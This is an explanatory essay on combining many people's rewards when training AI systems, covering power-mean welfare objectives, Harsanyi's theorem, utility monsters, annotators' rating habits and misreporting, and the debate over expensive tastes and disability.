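# Utility monsters, extreme raters and expensive tastes when many people's rewards are averaged

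## Stakeholders, rewards and the power mean

Developers who train an AI system to serve many people need a rule for combining their judgments into one number, because training optimises a single score. The usual rule is the average, which gives everyone the same formal weight. However, someone whose ratings vary widely between outcomes can outweigh many people whose ratings vary little. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described an extreme case, the utility monster, an imagined being that gains far more from resources than other people lose by giving them up. Rules that favour the worst-off reduce such influence, but they also give more to people who need more resources to be satisfied.

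Suppose ten people rate two chatbot answers, A and B, from 0 to 100. Nine of them give A 54 and B 50, and the tenth gives A 60 and B 100. The nine gaps of 4 points add up to 36, which is less than the tenth person's gap of 40, so B wins with an average of 55.0 to A's 54.6, although nine people in ten prefer A. B may well be the right choice if the tenth person really gains ten times as much from getting B as each of the others would from getting A, but it probably isn't if the tenth person just likes giving full marks.

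### Basic vocabulary

A stakeholder is a person or group whose reward is part of the objective that developers train an AI system on. The reward is a number for how good an outcome is for that stakeholder. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025), each stakeholder has a separate reward function, and the stakeholders may be demographic groups, parties with an interest in a company, or different sets of values.

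Utility means a reward that measures the person's real benefit, but a reward can differ from that benefit. Much training data comes from annotators, people who rate or compare AI outputs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that adding up the preferences they express may not reflect anyone's welfare, for instance when most annotators are insensitive to some form of identity discrimination.

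The main training method at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's judgments of a language model's outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how good people would find an output. They then adjust the language model so that its answers have a high expected reward. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) sets out the standard form, in which a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from a reference version. The judgments are often choices between two answers, which developers convert into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that relates the probability of each choice to the difference between the two answers' rewards.

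Many projects pool everyone's judgments into one reward model without mentioning stakeholders, but pooling is itself a rule for combining those judgments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a system trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimizes an implicit aggregation rule, which is not the same as society's preferences.

The classic defence of adding people's utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states it, the theorem assumes that every user's preferences over gambles fit an expected-utility function, that social preferences do too and treat users symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, the social ranking must follow the sum of individual utilities. *The Sign Estimator* uses this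 result to motivate learning a reward that adds up users' utilities. However, the theorem doesn't settle the units in which each person's utility is measured. A person's expected-utility function describes their choices equally well when doubled, but doubling it also doubles their influence on the sum.

### The power mean

The average belongs to a larger family. For n people with positive utilities u_1 to u_n, the power mean with parameter p is

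W_p = ((u_1^p + u_2^p + … + u_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

In words: raise each utility to the power p, take the average, then undo the power. Three members of the family matter most.

- At p = 1 the powers do nothing, and the result is the ordinary average. This is the utilitarian objective.
- At p = 0 the formula has no value of its own, but as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all utilities. This is the Nash objective.
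- As p approaches minus infinity, only the lowest utility counts. This is the maximin objective, which many papers call egalitarian or Rawlsian.

Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, use the power mean family to compare voting rules, and they note that the utilitarian version can reach its maximum when a single voter receives a large amount of utility. The geometric mean is highest when utilities are both high and equal. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, give a small example. An action that gives two people utilities of 3 and 0 has a higher sum than one that gives them 1 and 1, but a lower minimum.

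In the ten-person case, B loses its narrow lead when p drops to 0. The geometric mean is 54.6 for A and 53.6 for B, and the minimum is 54 for A and 50 for B.

The reason lies in how much an extra unit of utility counts for each person. Differentiating W_p shows that a small gain for person i raises the power mean in proportion to u_i^(p−1); the remaining factors are the same for everybody. Take three people with utilities of 1, 10 and 100, and set the weight of the poorest person at 1:

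| p | Weight at utility 1 | Weight at utility 10 | Weight at utility 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

At p = 1 an extra unit is worth the same whoever receives it. At p = 0 a hundredth of a unit for the person at 1 makes up for a whole unit lost by the person at 100, and at p = −1 a ten-thousandth of a unit is enough. The row for 0.9 is an example of a near-utilitarian objective, one with p at or just below 1. It reduces the best-off person's weight by about a third, a small reduction compared with the hundredfold one at p = 0.

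The weights depend on how high a person's utility is, not on how widely their ratings range. If the tenth person instead rates A at 10 and B at 50, the gap is still 40 points, but that person is now the worst-off under A. B wins on the average (50.0 to 49.6), the geometric mean (50.0 to 45.6) and the minimum (50 to 10). Lowering p therefore reduces the influence of a person whose ratings vary widely at the top of the scale and increases the influence of one whose ratings vary by the same amount at the bottom.

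Above p = 1, extra units count for more when they go to people who already have more, as the first row of the table shows. Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* gives an example with p = 2. Two people with 5 units each score 25 + 25 = 50 on the sum of squares, while 10 units for one and nothing for the other score 100, so the rule favours giving everything to one person. This is why most work on welfare stops at p = 1. For losses, which a developer wants to minimize, Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, shows that the inequality-averse values of p are instead 1 and above.

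Some papers call the same family "alpha-fairness" and use alpha = 1 − p. Setting alpha = 0 gives the average, alpha = 1 gives the Nash objective, and larger values favour the worst-off more. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, interpret alpha as an exchange rate, in which a one-unit gain for person i offsets a loss of (u_j/u_i)^alpha units for a better-off person j. They also object that alpha has no apparent meaning outside the formula, so practitioners have little basis for choosing it. Yet Kim and colleagues report that even small changes in p sometimes lead to dramatically different trained policies.

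When p is below 1, a developer also has to decide whether to average over chance before or after combining people's utilities. Suppose a policy tosses a coin between utilities of (9, 1) and (1, 9) for two people. Each outcome has a geometric mean of 3, so combining people first gives 3. Each person's expected utility is 5, and the geometric mean of those expectations is 5, so averaging over chance first gives 5. At p = 1, both orders give 5. Kim and colleagues describe combining people first as the better fit when a single run is what matters, and averaging over chance first as the better fit for a policy that will run many times.

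### Conditions behind the family

Moulin derives the family from a few conditions on how to rank lists of utilities. The ranking must be complete and transitive. A list must rank higher if one person gains and nobody loses (monotonicity), swapping utilities between people must make no difference (symmetry), and the ranking must have no sudden jumps (continuity). People who get the same utility from both options should not affect the choice between them (independence of unconcerned agents). Multiplying everybody's utility by the same positive number must not change the ranking (independence of common scale). Finally, a transfer that narrows the gap between two people while keeping their total constant must never count as a loss (the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle), which rules out every p above 1. These conditions leave the power family from p = 1 downwards. Its limit is leximin, a refinement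 of maximin that breaks ties at the lowest utility by comparing the second lowest, and so on.

Cousins adds two conditions so that the result keeps the units and scale of the original utilities, and concludes that the power mean is effectively the only reasonable family. That conclusion depends heavily on the common-scale condition. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) replaces it with a condition on adding constants to rewards instead of multiplying them, and arrives at a different family, which sums exponentials of rewards rather than powers. The additive condition seems to fit rewards without a natural zero better.

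### What has to be measurable

Each value of p requires certain assumptions about how utility can be measured and compared, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) set out in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*. If utilities cannot be compared between people at all, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies and no power mean is available. If units are comparable, so that one point means the same amount of benefit for everyone, the average is available. If only levels are comparable, so that we can tell who is worse off but not by how much, the minimum is available. Choosing p freely requires comparable units and a meaningful zero.

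The geometric mean's ranking can depend on where the scale's zero is. Relabelling the scale in the ten-person case to run from 1,000 to 1,100 leaves every gap between ratings unchanged, and B still leads on the average by 0.4 points. But the geometric mean, which favoured A before, now favours B, because a gain of 40 points near 1,000 is a small proportional change, so it barely discounts high utilities. A Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards, so anyone who applies the geometric mean (p = 0) to those rewards has to choose a zero first.

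Utilities of exactly zero cause a separate problem. In one of Moulin's examples, five office workers must choose one of six music programmes, and each programme gives at least one worker zero utility. The product of utilities is then zero for all six, so the Nash objective cannot rank them.

The Nash objective (p = 0) needs a zero point for each person's utility but, unlike the power means for neighbouring values of p, no common unit. Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every option, so the ranking stays the same. Moulin counts this as a considerable advantage where utility measures subjective taste. Chen and Hooker are less persuaded by the bargaining axioms that economists often cite in support of the Nash objective, because those axioms rule out comparisons between people, which judging fairness arguably requires.

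Moulin limits the theory to problems where utility has a fairly objective measure, such as the distance to a post office or the amount of a vitamin, and says that people's taste for a piece of cake has no common scale. Satisfaction with a chatbot's answer seems closer to taste for cake than to distance or vitamin intake.

In practice, developers tend to fix the units by convention. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder by a list of weights on the features of an outcome, scales every list to the same Euclidean length, and averages them. It acknowledges that averaging requires a common normalization and mentions the alternative of making each person's weights sum to one. The two conventions give people different amounts of influence. Someone who cares about a single feature has weights of (1, 0)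 under both. Someone who cares equally about two features has (0.5, 0.5) if weights sum to one and (0.71, 0.71) if they have length one, so scaling to length one gives that person 41% more influence.

### Three sources of a wide reward range

A stakeholder's reward range is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards they assign. A high-intensity stakeholder is one whose rewards vary much more between outcomes than other people's do. At least three things can produce such a wide range, and the numbers look the same in each case.

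One person's rewards can span a wider range than another's because that person really does have more to gain from the system. Somebody who relies on it to read medicine labels aloud has more at stake in its accuracy than somebody who uses it for trivia. In such cases the wide range is accurate, and a utilitarian objective is meant to count it.

Another explanation for extreme ratings is habit. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) observes that on a scale from 0 to 100, one annotator may score between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100, so giving everyone the same scale does not ensure that they use it the same way. Shared reference points might help, such as examples of a correct and an incorrect translation to define the two ends of the scale. Among the annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), who scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, the share of scores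 at either extreme ranged from 10% for one person to 81% for another. They were judging quality, not reporting what they stood to gain, so a difference in benefit is a poor explanation. Rescaling everyone's ratings to a common range corrects the average if habit is the only cause, but it discards information that a utilitarian objective needs if people really do differ in how much they benefit.

The remaining source is deliberate exaggeration, and the incentive for it depends on p. Moulin imagines people with different tastes sharing a radio. Under the sum, a station with a few very vocal supporters may get all the airtime, so listeners gain by overstating their enjoyment, whereas under the egalitarian rule they gain by understating it. The Nash objective gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans, whatever intensity they claim, although people can still gain by misreporting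 their zero point.

RLHF methods for groups with diverse preferences are vulnerable in the same way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two of them give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. One maximizes the utility of the worst-off annotator. With the other, a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, reduce the welfare the trained system produces to almost nothing. The theorem is little evidence of how often annotators try this.

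## Thought experiments about people who gain more than others

Philosophers have mostly discussed people who really do gain far more than others from the same resources. This case is harder than that of people who exaggerate their ratings, which better measurement might correct. Utilitarianism, the view that we should always choose whatever produces the most total utility, implies that people with more capacity for pleasure should get more. The economist Francis Edgeworth accepted this conclusion in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), but Nozick thought it was a reason to reject utilitarianism.

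### Nozick's argument

The utility monster takes up only two sentences of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It is a being that gets "enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others" than those others lose. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The right choice is always the one that produces the most total utility.
2. There could be a being that gains far more utility from any sacrifice of other people than they lose.
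3. If it existed, the right choice would be to sacrifice everyone else to it.
4. That would be wrong.
5. So the right choice is not always the one that produces the most total utility.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and the other two steps follow from them. Three objections to step 2 are that nobody can imagine such a being, that its gains would shrink as it got more, and that its utility has no common unit with ours. Some utilitarians instead reject step 4, because they think Harsanyi's theorem leaves no acceptable alternative to step 1. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell (2021) also argues against step 4, using a monster that starts out in great suffering.

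For a fixed group of people, ranking options by total or average utility gives the same order, so the argument also applies to the utilitarian objective (p = 1). Suppose an apple gives an ordinary person 1 unit of utility and the monster 100. Taking one apple from each of 99 people and giving them all to the monster lowers those people's total utility by 99 units and raises the monster's by 9,900. Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to Nozick, attributes the problem to utilitarians' subjective measure of utility, which allows for a being that enjoys everything more.

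Nozick's own objection to utilitarianism is more general than the monster example. People go to the dentist because they will benefit later from the pain they suffer now. Nozick argues that society is not a person who could make that kind of trade, so an individual sacrificed for others gets nothing in return. This objection would apply even to forcibly taking one apple from one person, however modest the gain to someone else. Chappell therefore separates general complaints about sacrifice and rights from the complaint specific to the monster, that one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's combined. The complaint specific to the monster is the one that carries over to averaged rewards.

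Nozick brings up the utility monster while discussing animals and immediately adds that people may be "utility devourers" in relation to them, so the monster need not be imaginary. If people always gained more from eating an animal than the animal lost, a rule that maximized total utility would almost always sacrifice the animal.

### Whether we can imagine the monster

Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a utility monster is deeply impossible. Suppose the monster has taken everything above starvation rations from several billion people. A small fraction of its resources would relieve an enormous amount of misery, so leaving them with the monster maximizes utility only if its life is millions of times better than any life we know. The gap would have to resemble the one between our lives and those of barely conscious creatures such as oysters. Parfit concluded that we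 cannot picture such a life and that this casts doubt on the example.

Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, objects that Parfit shows only that no utility monster exists, whereas a moral theory should also cover possible beings, including artificial ones that somebody might build. This seems to miss half of Parfit's point. If nobody can picture a life a million times better than ours, our conviction that feeding the monster would be wrong is probably about some lesser creature.

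Nozick's wording suggests a better objection. His monster has greater *gains* in utility, although Barta and others quote the line as greater "sums". A being can gain a great deal from each apple without ever being well off. Suppose it starts at −2,000 and gains 100 per apple, while everyone else starts at 50 and gains 1. Giving this being all ten apples produces the most utility but leaves it at −1,000, still by far the worst off. So giving one being all the apples can maximize utility without making its life millions of times better than ours. But it is much less obvious that giving this being the apples is wrong, and Chappell's reply builds on that.

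Parfit thought utilitarianism was still open to objection because we can imagine another utility monster, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Ten billion people with a utility of 100 each have a total of one trillion, and two trillion people with a utility of 1 each have twice that. A utilitarian who maximizes the total must prefer the second world because it has so many more people, even though each life is much worse. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

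Maximizing the average avoids this result, since 100 is higher than 1. But Nozick points out that it has another strange result, which is that it would let someone kill everyone else if doing so made him happier than the previous average. Even in a fixed population, a group's size can sway the average just as the intensity of one person's gains can. If a thousand people gain 1 unit each and ten people lose 90 each, the average rises. A group that supplies most of the ratings has the same kind of advantage when developers pool them.

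### Diminishing returns

Most things are worth less to us the more of them we have, which limits how much a utilitarian would give to any one person. Suppose an ordinary person gets 50 units of utility from a first meal, 10 from a second and 2 from a third, and a utility monster gets ten times as much from each (500, 100 and 20). If eleven meals are shared between the monster and nine other people, the highest total comes from giving the monster two and everybody else one. If the monster instead got 500 units from every meal, the highest total would come from giving it all eleven.

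Barta classifies monsters by how the value of an extra unit of resources changes as they consume more. If it stays high, nobody else ever gets anything. If it stays constant but low, other people come first until their own extra units are worth less than the monster's, and then the monster takes everything that is left. Barta's example is a king who lets his peasants eat, but never until they are full. If everyone can eventually have enough, as with giants who need more food than miniature people but do get full, then sufficient resources satisfy everybody. Barta finds this last kind of monster acceptable. That seems right, since a tall person who needs more food than a short one isn't exploiting anybody.

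This reply changes Nozick's case more than it refutes it. Nozick stipulates that the monster gains more from *any* sacrifice, so its returns can't shrink below other people's. Barta tries to rule out insatiable monsters by arguing that nobody can have a duty to supply infinite resources, but he concedes that a monster could simply want everything available. That leaves the empirical claim that real people's returns diminish, which is plausible for food and money. It is less clear for the rewards in AI training, because nothing like appetite forces them to level off.

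The flattening can also come from the rule instead of the person. The philosopher Luca Stroppa discusses what he calls the Monstrous Conclusion, the claim that for any population there is a better one consisting of a single individual. He avoids it by giving extra welfare less moral importance the more welfare a person already has, so that the total value of one person's welfare never exceeds a limit. Power means with a negative p have a similar ceiling, while the ordinary mean (p = 1) has none. If nine people have a utility of 1, then at p = −1 the tenth person can raise the mean from 1 to at most about 1.11, however high that person's utility goes.

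### The need for a common scale

All these examples depend on comparing one person's units of utility with another's. People's choices between gambles don't give us that comparison, because multiplying all of someone's utilities by 100 leaves their choices unchanged. So a utilitarian who counts only preferences can't meaningfully call anyone a utility monster until someone puts everyone's utilities on a common scale. The term is already meaningful for a utilitarian who counts felt pleasure and suffering, because one being might feel more than another whether or not we can measure it.

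This is a good objection to careless uses of Nozick's example, but it only postpones the problem. Anyone adding up preferences has to choose a scale, and on that scale someone may turn out to have enormous influence. Whoever chose the scale then needs an argument to show whether the scale is wrong or the influence is justified.

Scaling everybody's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1 limits the problem but doesn't remove it. One person who rates A at 1 and B at 0 still outweighs two people who each rate B 0.4 above A and have other options as their best and worst. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation instead would reduce the influence of people who see everything as either wonderful or terrible. But the standard deviation depends on which outcomes we include and how likely we think they are.

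Adding up utilities can also give less weight to people who care more about others. Imagine five siblings, each of whose utility is their own benefit plus a tenth of each sibling's benefit, except that the eldest adds a fifth instead of a tenth. In the total, a unit of benefit for the eldest counts 1.4 times (once for the eldest and a tenth for each of the four others), while a unit for any other sibling counts 1.5 times. A completely selfish person among altruists would get more weight than the others, even without enjoying anything more than they do.

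### Accepting the conclusion: Harsanyi's theorem

Some people accept that a utilitarian would have to feed the monster and conclude that we should learn to live with it. An online essay, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, argues this for AI. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want after fuller reflection.) The essay uses a variant of Harsanyi's theorem with three conditions:

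- Every person, and the AI, ranks gambles by expected utility.
- If everyone prefers one gamble to another, so does the AI.
- There is at least one pair of options that everyone ranks the same way, with no ties.

The first condition requires, among other things, that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which of the two ranks higher. Together, the three conditions imply that the AI must maximize the expected value of a weighted sum, c_1·U_1 + c_2·U_2 + … + c_n·U_n, where U_i is person i's utility function and c_i is a fixed weight.

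A lottery for two people shows what goes wrong with other rules. Take the earlier coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9), and compare it with a certain 4 for each person, using an AI that combines people's utilities before averaging over chance:

| Option | Expected utility of each person | Expected average | Expected geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
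| 4 for each person for certain | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both people prefer the toss, and so does an AI that uses the average. In this lottery the two options tie at p = 0.5, and an AI that uses any lower value, such as the geometric mean (p = 0), refuses the toss. Near-utilitarian objectives have the same problem, but over a narrower range of guaranteed amounts. At p = 0.9 the toss scores 4.81, so the AI would choose a guaranteed 4.9 each instead, even though both people prefer the toss.

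The essay treats this as decisive, since it seems ridiculous to claim to serve a group while choosing what every member likes less. But fairness may justify refusing the toss. Both people want it beforehand, yet one of them will certainly end up with 1, and the other's 9 does nothing for the loser. Someone who judges outcomes by how people actually end up, and not by their prospects, can reasonably prefer 4 for each. The essay answers that equality only matters because people dislike risk, and that their utilities already include this dislike. That doesn't seem enough, because a dislike of risk describes how someone trades off their own possible futures, not how much one person should lose so that another can gain.

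An AI that averages over chance first would respect the unanimous preference but break the first condition. (9, 1) for certain and (1, 9) for certain each score 3, yet the toss between them scores 5, and no ranking by expected utility can put a toss between two equally good options above both. Fairness is again a possible defence, because the toss gives both people a chance.

A commenter on the essay imagines two agents, one that wants the universe full of paperclips and one that wants it full of staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that picks paperclips leaves the second agent with nothing, which is worse for that agent than fighting, while a 50–50 lottery is better for both than fighting. The commenter concludes that trying to leave nobody worse off can conflict with ranking by expected utility.

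Even if we accept all three conditions, we don't have to favor the utility monster. The theorem leaves the weights open, and the essayist concedes in the comments that multiplying the monster's utility by a small coefficient would keep it from dominating. Giving one person all the weight and everybody else none also satisfies the conditions, because whatever everyone prefers, that person prefers too. To get from a weighted sum to the plain average, we need equal weights on a common scale, which we lack according to the previous objection. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore a serious argument for p = 1 over lower values, but not for any particular person's share of influence.

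### A monster that suffers

Chappell keeps the monster's large gains but has it start from terrible suffering. The Negative Utility Monster cannot die and is in agony at every moment of an extremely long life. We have a large pile of resources that belongs to nobody, and any amount that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. A utilitarian would give the monster the whole pile, and Chappell thinks this is very plausibly correct. If so, the idea that one individual's interests could outweigh everyone else's is not absurd in itself.

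He also considers a harsher version, in which relieving the monster means taking resources that people already have, even if they die as a result. He grants that the utilitarian verdict is much less obvious in this version, though he still thinks it defensible. Nozick's objection about separate lives applies fully to it, so Chappell's strongest case is the one with unowned resources. That case also suits his purposes because it isolates the complaint about favoring one person over many.

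Chappell suggests that Nozick's original monster may seem so much worse because we are imagining a being whose happiness has an upper limit. He notes that it would seem foolish to trade fifty guaranteed extra years of good life for a 50% chance of a hundred and a 50% chance of instant death, so a hundred good years don't seem twice as valuable as fifty. Suffering has no comparable limit, since more years of agony keep making a life worse. On this view, we are right that sacrificing everyone to the being we actually picture would be terrible, and utilitarians would agree.

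His other explanation is that readers who insist they can picture a limitless monster may hold a prioritarian view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines this as giving extra weight to gains and losses for people at lower levels of well-being. On this view, Nozick's monster's further gains count for less because it is already well off, while the suffering monster's gains count for more. Lowering p produces the same pattern, provided the zero of the scale lies below the suffering monster's agony.

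Some judgments fit neither explanation. In an example that Chappell credits to a referee, the monster is at −220 and nine other people are at −200. There are ten resources, each worth 2 points to the monster or 1 point to anyone else. Giving all ten to the monster brings everybody to −200. Giving one to each person leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199. This second result has a lower total and is less equal, but some people prefer it. No power mean with p at or below 1 ranks it higher, wherever we set the zero. Chappell thinks it is unfair to treat people identically when their needs differ, but he admits he might be wrong.

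Thought experiments about suffering rather than happiness raise a problem for anyone who wants to favour the worst-off. Chappell notes that Theron Pummer has described a "Priority Monster", so badly off that its slightest relief would justify greatly harming everybody else.

### Long-lived people

People who live longer than average are more realistic candidates for utility monsters. Suppose everyone gets the same benefit from the same amount of resources in a year, with diminishing returns. Total benefit is highest when everyone has the same amount per year, so a person who lives K times as long gets K times as much over a lifetime. With S short-lived people and L long-lived people, each short-lived person gets (S + L)/(S + K·L) of an equal lifetime share. This example doesn't require anyone to have a mysterious capacity for joy, and it mostly avoids the problem of comparing units because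 everyone's yearly benefit works the same way.

In Australia the median age at death is about 84 for women and 78 for men. The longer-lived half of the population live roughly 40% longer than the other half, so each shorter-lived person would get 83% of an equal share. Someone who lived 969 years, like Methuselah, would get about twelve times an ordinary person's share, but in a population of a million everyone else would lose only about a thousandth of one percent. Shorter-lived people would get a tenth of an equal share if half the population lived 19 times as long as the other half.

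Whether long-lived people are utility monsters depends on what we find objectionable about such monsters. They aren't utility monsters on Parfit's understanding, because their lives are nowhere near millions of times better than other people's. If a monster is any group whose larger gains leave other people with too little, the answer depends on how little is too little, and 83% of an equal share hardly seems too little. Nozick would object to the transfer whatever its size, because he opposes taking from some people on the ground that others would benefit more. Someone who thinks that dying early is itself a misfortune might want the transfer to go to the short-lived instead. Lowering p has that effect if we apply p to lifetime utility and the extra years are worth living, because the short-lived are then the worse-off group.

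### Conflicts and their frequency

In the same chapter as the utility monster, Nozick imagines someone who enjoys swinging a baseball bat but whose only place to swing it is blocked by a cow. He asks how killing the cow for that pleasure would differ from killing it for the pleasure of eating it. Such comparisons, Nozick writes, leave open "which view to change". A reader who finds no difference might decide that swinging the bat is all right after all. Similarly, the monster shows that maximizing total utility conflicts with a judgment most people share, but a utilitarian may keep the rule and give up the judgment.

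We also can't learn from an invented case how often the conflict arises, because its author chooses the numbers. For a developer who averages rewards, the frequency depends on how much people's real reward ranges differ and how often the people with the widest ranges determine the outcome.

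## Thought experiments about people who are costly to satisfy

Unlike Nozick's monster, which gains too much from resources, some people gain too little, so a rule that tries to make everyone equally satisfied has to give them more than their neighbours. These people have a low conversion rate, meaning that they get less utility from a unit of resource than other stakeholders do. People with expensive tastes have a low rate because of what they like, and many philosophers think this gives them no claim to a larger share. But an illness or a disability can lower the rate just as much, and then a larger share seems fair.

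A taste for costly things isn't always expensive in this sense. In *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, Kaplow (2006) compares someone who likes a $5 good with someone who likes a $10 good. If the $10 good gives its buyer twice the benefit, both people do equally well on the same income.

### Claret and plovers' eggs

The usual example comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who imagined one person who is satisfied with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without vintage claret and plovers' eggs. He gave it in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), a reply to the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls had argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities are just only if they help the worst-off. He measured how well off people are by their primary goods, the things anyone needs whatever their plans, such as liberties, opportunities and income. By this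 measure, Arrow's two people are equally well off if they have the same income.

Arrow used expensive tastes to criticize Rawls's measure for ignoring satisfaction, though they later became an objection to equalizing satisfaction. His next example is a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. If an equal income doesn't make this person equally well off, Rawls has to add health to the list of primary goods. Somebody must then decide how much income a given amount of health is worth, which brings back the problem of comparing people's utilities.

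Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, used expensive tastes to argue against equality of welfare, the view that we should transfer resources until no further transfer would make people more equal in welfare. He imagines a wealthy man writing his will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one is a poet with humble needs, and two others have costly ambitions in politics and sculpture. If the father wants his children to have equal welfare, he must leave the playboy more than the poet. Dworkin thinks the blind child has a fair claim to more, but that someone who needs champagne to be as content as a beer drinker does not. He places the claims of the politician and the sculptor somewhere in between.

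Dworkin's main case is Louis, who deliberately trains himself to want ancient claret and plovers' eggs, and then needs extra money to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Equality of welfare would give him that money at everyone else's expense. *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight 2009) quotes Dworkin's explanation that Louis is trying to improve his life. Dworkin thinks this makes Louis's claim, if anything, less appealing than that of someone who tries a luxury on a whim and gets hooked.

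Kaplow points out that equality of welfare wouldn't encourage everyone to copy Louis, because under full equality people end up with the same welfare whatever their tastes, so they gain nothing by developing expensive ones. They might, however, be less careful about acquiring such tastes by accident. The stronger complaint about Louis is that other people have to give up resources because of his choice.

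### The disabled person and the pleasure-wizard

The economist Amartya Sen made the opposite objection, against utilitarianism, in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). In his restatement in *Equality of What?* (1979), a disabled person, A, gets half as much utility from any given income as B, a "pleasure-wizard". A utilitarian dividing a fixed income between them gives B more, because B gets more utility from it. A is then worse off in two ways, with less income and less utility from any given amount.

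For example, suppose there are 100 units of income to divide, and that utility is the square root of income for A and twice the square root for B. Total utility is highest when A gets 20 units and B gets 80, which gives A a utility of 4.5 and B 17.9. Leximin, which favours the worst-off, gives A 80 units and B 20, so that both have a utility of 8.9. Sen adds that Rawls's principle gives A neither more nor less because of the disability, since it is based only on primary goods. Here, each would get 50 units.

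Now suppose that A is a healthy gourmet who also gets half as much utility as B from any income. The utilities are the same as before, so the utilitarian still gives A 20 units and leximin still gives A 80. Welfarism is Sen's term for the view that we can judge a situation entirely by the utilities in it. Every power mean is welfarist. Changing p can change how much A gets, but the disabled A and the gourmet get the same share for any given p, because the rule doesn't take into account why A's utility is low.

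Sen's objection doesn't apply to every disability, because a utilitarian gives less only to people whose condition reduces the utility they get from additional income. Sen stresses that a person with low total utility may gain more from the next unit of income than others do. Suppose A needs 20 units for medical treatment but is otherwise like B. Total utility is highest when A gets 60 units and B gets 40, so that each has 40 left after the treatment. Arrow's haemophiliac seems closer to this case.

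One response is to rule out the utilitarian result directly. Sen's *Rawls Versus Bentham* (1974) uses the Weak Equity Axiom, which says that a person who is more deprived in other respects must not also receive less income. The utilitarian rule violates this axiom. Sen later called it unnecessarily demanding for this purpose, because giving even some weight to how badly off people are is enough to disagree with the utilitarian.

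Leximin helps the disabled A, but it has its own problem with people who are costly to satisfy. Sen notes that it ranks utilities of (3, 2) above both (4, 1) and (10, 1), however much the better-off person loses. It also ignores how many people lose. Sen reports a proof that, under two standard conditions, full leximin follows even from a weaker rule that gives the worse-off person priority only when exactly two people are affected, so weakening the rule in this way does not fix the problem if we accept those conditions.

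Arrow gave an example in which medical procedures keep some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. Maximin seems to require those procedures. He also described someone who can't get much pleasure from anything, so that person's needs would determine policy for everybody. Rawls thought such conflicts wouldn't arise in practice, because improving the prospects of the better-off also tends to help the worst-off. Arrow thought this was clearly false, since a government can cut taxes for the rich and welfare payments at the same time. He added that if it were true, maximin and maximizing the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies.

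Utilities can also hide a disadvantage completely. Sen supposes that the disabled person is as happy as everyone else because of a jolly disposition or low expectations. Under leximin, there is then no reason to give him anything extra, although he still can't move around as others can. Sen proposed equalizing basic capabilities instead, meaning what people are able to do.

### Chosen and unchosen tastes

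Many egalitarians have tried to distinguish Louis from the disabled person by asking whether each is responsible for their situation. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) describes two people who each need twice the usual resources to reach an ordinary level of welfare. One shops at Fortnum's, an expensive London store, because he can't be bothered to walk to the market, and the other needs kidney dialysis. Cohen would compensate the kidney patient but not the shopper, who could easily avoid the waste. He finds grumpy people harder to judge, since it's often unclear whether their grumpiness is their own fault.

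The philosopher Richard Arneson had proposed equality of opportunity for welfare, which allows unequal welfare where it results from people's own choices. Cohen agrees that this handles Louis's case, but he wants to equalize access to advantage, which includes resources and abilities as well as welfare. He argues that a cheerful person with paralysed legs should get a wheelchair even if he has every opportunity to be happy without one.

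Cohen and Dworkin both refuse to pay for Louis's claret, but they disagree about tastes people didn't choose. In one of Cohen's examples, Fred loves fishing, which he can afford, and Paul loves photography, which he can't. Paul could afford to fish too, but he hates it and couldn't have helped hating it. Under Dworkin's theory, equality of resources, Paul gets nothing extra because he can buy whatever Fred can. Cohen would subsidize Paul's photography. He makes a similar point about people who need heavy sweaters and a lot of fuel to be as comfortable in winter as everyone else. Their taste for warmth is expensive, but it would be odd to blame them for it.

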